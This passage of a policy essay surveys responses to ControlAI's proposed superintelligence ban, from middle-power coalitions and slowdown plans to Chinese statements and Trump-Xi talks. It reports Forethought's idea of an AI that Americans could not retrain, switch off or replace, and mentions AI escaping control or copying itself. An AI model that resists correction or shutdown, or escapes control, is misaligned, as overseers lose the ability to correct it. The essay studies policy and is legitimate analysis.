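They easily meet the GDP threshold but are about 910 million people short of the population threshold. India, with nearly 1.5 billion people, could close the gap alone. Without India or China, the coalition would need countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, and losing any one of these four would put it back below 20% of the world's population. These countries would have to give up American and Chinese AI services while hoping to catch up with richer countries. The coalition would include ASML but not TSMC, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and is unlikely to join sanctions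 against it.

### Why countries might refuse, and what could go wrong

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what such pressure would take, but an "outright impossible sell". Members cannot easily back out halfway, and any member that deserts the others can expect a large reward. The United States could offer one government a trade deal or better AI, and threaten another with tariffs or the loss of military protection.

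The paper concedes that its first version doesn't deal with this. It suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but relies more on members' conviction. It argues that a government would be hard to bribe if it thinks even the best outcome of the race is an American AI dismantling its state. That may be true of a few governments, but it has to be true of governments whose populations make up a fifth of humanity. Heavy penalties for leaving also make joining riskier, and they wouldn't help before the agreement takes effect, when the United States could still lure away likely members without penalty.

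ControlAI accepts that a superpower might also decide that the sanctions are worth it. A government that thinks superintelligence is close and would bring total victory may put up with even complete isolation for a few years. ControlAI therefore proposes starting early, while trade and diplomacy can still change a superpower's mind. But governments are also less likely to accept the costs early, before most of them believe that superintelligence is coming.

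The most serious worry is that invoking a right of self-defence would start the war the ban is supposed to prevent. In ControlAI's model of the race, a frightened country attacks the leader's AI programme, and under the ban a coalition would claim the right to do the same. Most lawyers read the UN Charter as allowing self-defence only against an armed attack or, at most, an imminent one, and training an AI is neither in any ordinary sense.

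One reply is that clear threats prevent wars. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that countries should make it clear they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates and they never have to use it. MIRI would limit force to narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and only after other methods have failed. MIRI also argues that frightened countries may attack with or without a treaty.

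Written red lines and gradual penalties improve on the vague, all-or-nothing threats that ControlAI doubted middle powers could use. But a superpower outside the agreement would not admit inspectors. Members would have to decide whether it had crossed the last red line from satellite images and spies' reports, which are weaker evidence than inspections, and then decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed country.

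### Bargaining with the United States

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives middle powers almost the opposite advice. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that other countries should help the United States beat China in exchange for access to the best AI. They could host secure data centres and invest in AI companies. They should also keep up relations with China, so that they could credibly threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment there instead if the United States cut them off. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres.

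Forethought's second line of defence is to ask the United States to design its superintelligence so that it refuses to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be reliable only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it. Forethought admits that this means permanently handing military and political power to AI, and that the idea might seem insane to the United States.

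This advice has a practical advantage over ControlAI's, because one country can start following it without waiting for a fifth of the world. Forethought also says middle powers should demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance. But it expects a refusal if the risk of losing control looks low, and it sees a pause as only a stopgap.

Both plans depend on the same leverage, chiefly chips and the machines that make them. A middle power that trades this leverage for access to AI helps the leading country build AI faster. That may be a good bargain if the leading country can control what it builds. But if ControlAI is right that nobody can control superintelligence, the middle power will have sped up its own destruction, and an AI's promise to respect its borders won't protect it.

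## How politicians, researchers and governments have responded

ControlAI's most visible success with politicians has been in two middle powers, Britain and Canada. In August 2026 it counted more than 125 UK lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of its campaign against superintelligence. It has briefed more than 400 lawmakers, as well as the British prime minister's office. The British supporters come from at least three parties and include the former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Even if all 125 sat in the UK Parliament, they would make up fewer than one in ten of its roughly 1,450 members.

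The Guardian reported on 8 December 2025 that scores of UK parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Regulation can be much less strict than a ban, and an MP can want binding rules in the UK without having a view on whether the United States or China could win a race to superintelligence.

Two of the endorsements ControlAI publishes come closer to its argument about rivalry. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wants an international agreement that covers the risks of superintelligence. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former UK defence secretary, writes that every breakthrough technology "reshapes the balance of power", but that with superintelligence "control must come first". Neither mentions China, though Browne's reasoning is close to ControlAI's.

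ControlAI gives no matching count of supporters for the United States. A British MP gives up little by backing a ban, since Britain isn't one of the two countries racing, but a member of Congress who backed one would have to answer the charge of handing the lead to China. So the numbers are fair evidence that ControlAI can persuade legislators in middle powers, which its plan for a coalition needs, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can persuade the people who could end the race.

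### Early readers of A Narrow Path

In October 2024, ControlAI's staff posted *A Narrow Path* on an online forum where many readers already took extinction from AI seriously. Several readers agreed with the paper's aims. One thought the summary was essentially right and objected only that the plan should end with making people more intelligent.

Another reader checked the factual claims in the introduction and judged about half of them accurate. The plan supported its claim that people can create AI to rival humanity by citing an article by someone who had given ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023. It gave no source for its estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars to build. The checker suspected that both claims might be true anyway, and thought the sourcing was about normal for advocacy. The claim that scientists and world leaders acknowledge the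 danger was better supported. A third reader disputed a claim the checker had accepted, that AI companies call superintelligence a matter of "when" rather than "if". One of the two sources was an essay an Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity, and both described what could happen rather than what would.

Most of these faults do little to weaken the argument about China, which hardly depends on the introduction. The cost estimate matters more, because the cheaper superintelligence is to build, the more places inspectors have to watch.

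The rule against AI improving AI met stronger resistance. One critic argued that it would stop few dangers that the plan's other rules didn't cover, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The critic wanted to keep the other rules and rely more on reacting to dangers as they appear. The plan's writers replied that they had limited the rule to "found systems", but another reader still thought it burdensome.

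ControlAI would find it hard to drop the ban on automated research, because under a treaty without one, each country would fear that the other was about to pull ahead.

One reader also worried about who would switch off a dangerous model. Under the plan, data-centre operators or AI developers would do it in an emergency, but they might hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money. The reader wanted to give the regulator that power and let companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly, then noticed that the plan's proposed chip controls might eventually serve the same purpose.

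### Slowing down instead of stopping

By 2026 other researchers were proposing ways out of the race that require less of governments. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. According to Axios' *First look*, they don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but they believe the US and China could agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would then scale up openly over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders can check their work.

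The delay is nearly as long as ControlAI's 20 years. The two plans differ more in what companies may do in the meantime. ControlAI would keep them well away from superintelligence throughout. Under the slowdown, companies would keep approaching it, and researchers could study each new system before anyone built the next. That is an advantage if people can only learn to control very capable AI by working with it. But as companies get closer to superintelligence, a country that decides to cheat needs less time to reach it, so inspectors have less time to catch the cheating.

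The openness that Kokotajlo wants is also awkward for ControlAI, because Leahy and Alfour complained that American companies give away strategic assets by publishing their techniques. Such disclosures can reassure a rival if both countries have agreed to slow down, but a country that breaks the deal keeps what it has learned. The AI Futures Project expects a difficult reception. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles, and Kokotajlo says it is still good to recommend what would work, even if the audience probably won't listen.

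RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026), would have the United States put off the choice. RAND's researchers think nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, so the government should spend money now to keep its options open. The government would seek an advantage over other countries while also developing ways to monitor compute, technology to verify possible agreements, and emergency plans. ControlAI could welcome the work on verification, since a treaty needs it. But the strategy also keeps open the option to race, and a Chinese official could reasonably see it as preparation for that.

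Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks what safety rules would cost. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. The main American safety bills of that year called for large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, while training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

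An extra 2% would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. If a factor of ten is worth one to two years, the rules would shorten the United States' lead by roughly three to six days. Selling China advanced chips would shorten it far more, and by the figures Alexander uses could shrink the advantage to about twofold. He also thinks safety rules might help the United States compete, because they push companies to guard against both theft of their models and the models' own attempts to escape.

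Alexander's argument is a good answer to people who oppose modest safety rules because of China, but it doesn't apply to ControlAI's ban. With a lead of one or two years, the US could pause for some months without falling behind, but not for 20 years. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. He accepts that the Chinese threat would become a relevant objection if rules slowed American AI substantially, especially once China can make enough chips of its own, which he expects in the 2030s.

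Large Washington think tanks have also taken up the question. In a September 2026 Brookings podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan joined Thomas Wright to discuss whether runaway AI is a real danger and whether fear of extinction is distracting people from more immediate threats. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, was blunter in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He called it "complete BS" that China won't slow down if America does and that America must therefore run as fast as possible. If he is right, ControlAI has an easier task than it supposes, because it assumes in its data-centre essay that Chinese companies will carry on unless a treaty stops them.

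Leicht and the Apart Research red-teamer responded directly to ControlAI's proposals, Leicht on the middle-power coalition and the red-teamer on enforcement inside China, but both mainly asked whether a treaty would work. The better-known opponents address the general position that America should stop or slow down. One of them, Amodei, shares part of ControlAI's worry. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control and also argued against letting China lead. Bauschard calls this a contradiction, but the two positions can be compatible, because a country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. However, it is hard to persuade China to accept a proposal to slow down while America stays ahead.

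### What Beijing has said

The Chinese government had named loss of control as a risk before ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea to a safety framework that appeared in September 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. Its drafters wrote that they couldn't rule out a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Rules from May 2026 require developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to be able to block improper behaviour. In July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

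None of this commits China to building less powerful AI. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. But Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing was rejecting those calls at the same time. The state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Chen's warnings were partly about American models, which he thought could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears American AI has reason to want limits on it, but also to catch up.

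The Party journal Qiushi went further in November, when it warned of an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article is still useful evidence against the claim that nobody in the Chinese system takes extinction seriously, though supporters of a treaty would want to see the same concern in a Chinese negotiating position.

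### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. After Trump and Xi met in late September, the White House said the two had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When American officials talk about limiting SI or winning at it, they may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as military software, rather than AI that could outcompete humanity.

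Trump had expected little from the September meeting. He said he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, in a remark reported by Bloomberg and quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control. Trump rejected global regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Trump announced the "joint guardrails". He has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", which jacquesthibs uses as a title.

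The only guardrail with any public detail concerns military AI. In an interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi both want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person taking part (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

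Such a promise could make an accidental war less likely, but it would do much less than ControlAI's treaty because it doesn't limit how capable an AI may become or how much compute a company may use to train one. Each country would also struggle to tell whether the other's officers made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. And if ControlAI is right about superintelligence, such a system could overpower an army without any officer's approval.

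Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, the day Qiushi published its warning, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump had told technology executives in September that he preferred self-regulation to government rules, and he has urged unrestricted development to outpace China, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026).

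Yet Trump also says the United States is ahead "by a lot", in a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If they are right, the United States has more time to negotiate than people urging it to speed up usually acknowledge, and it could offer a slowdown without soon losing its lead. But an administration that believes it is winning easily may see little reason to offer one. Trump and Xi still have tariffs to settle and are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
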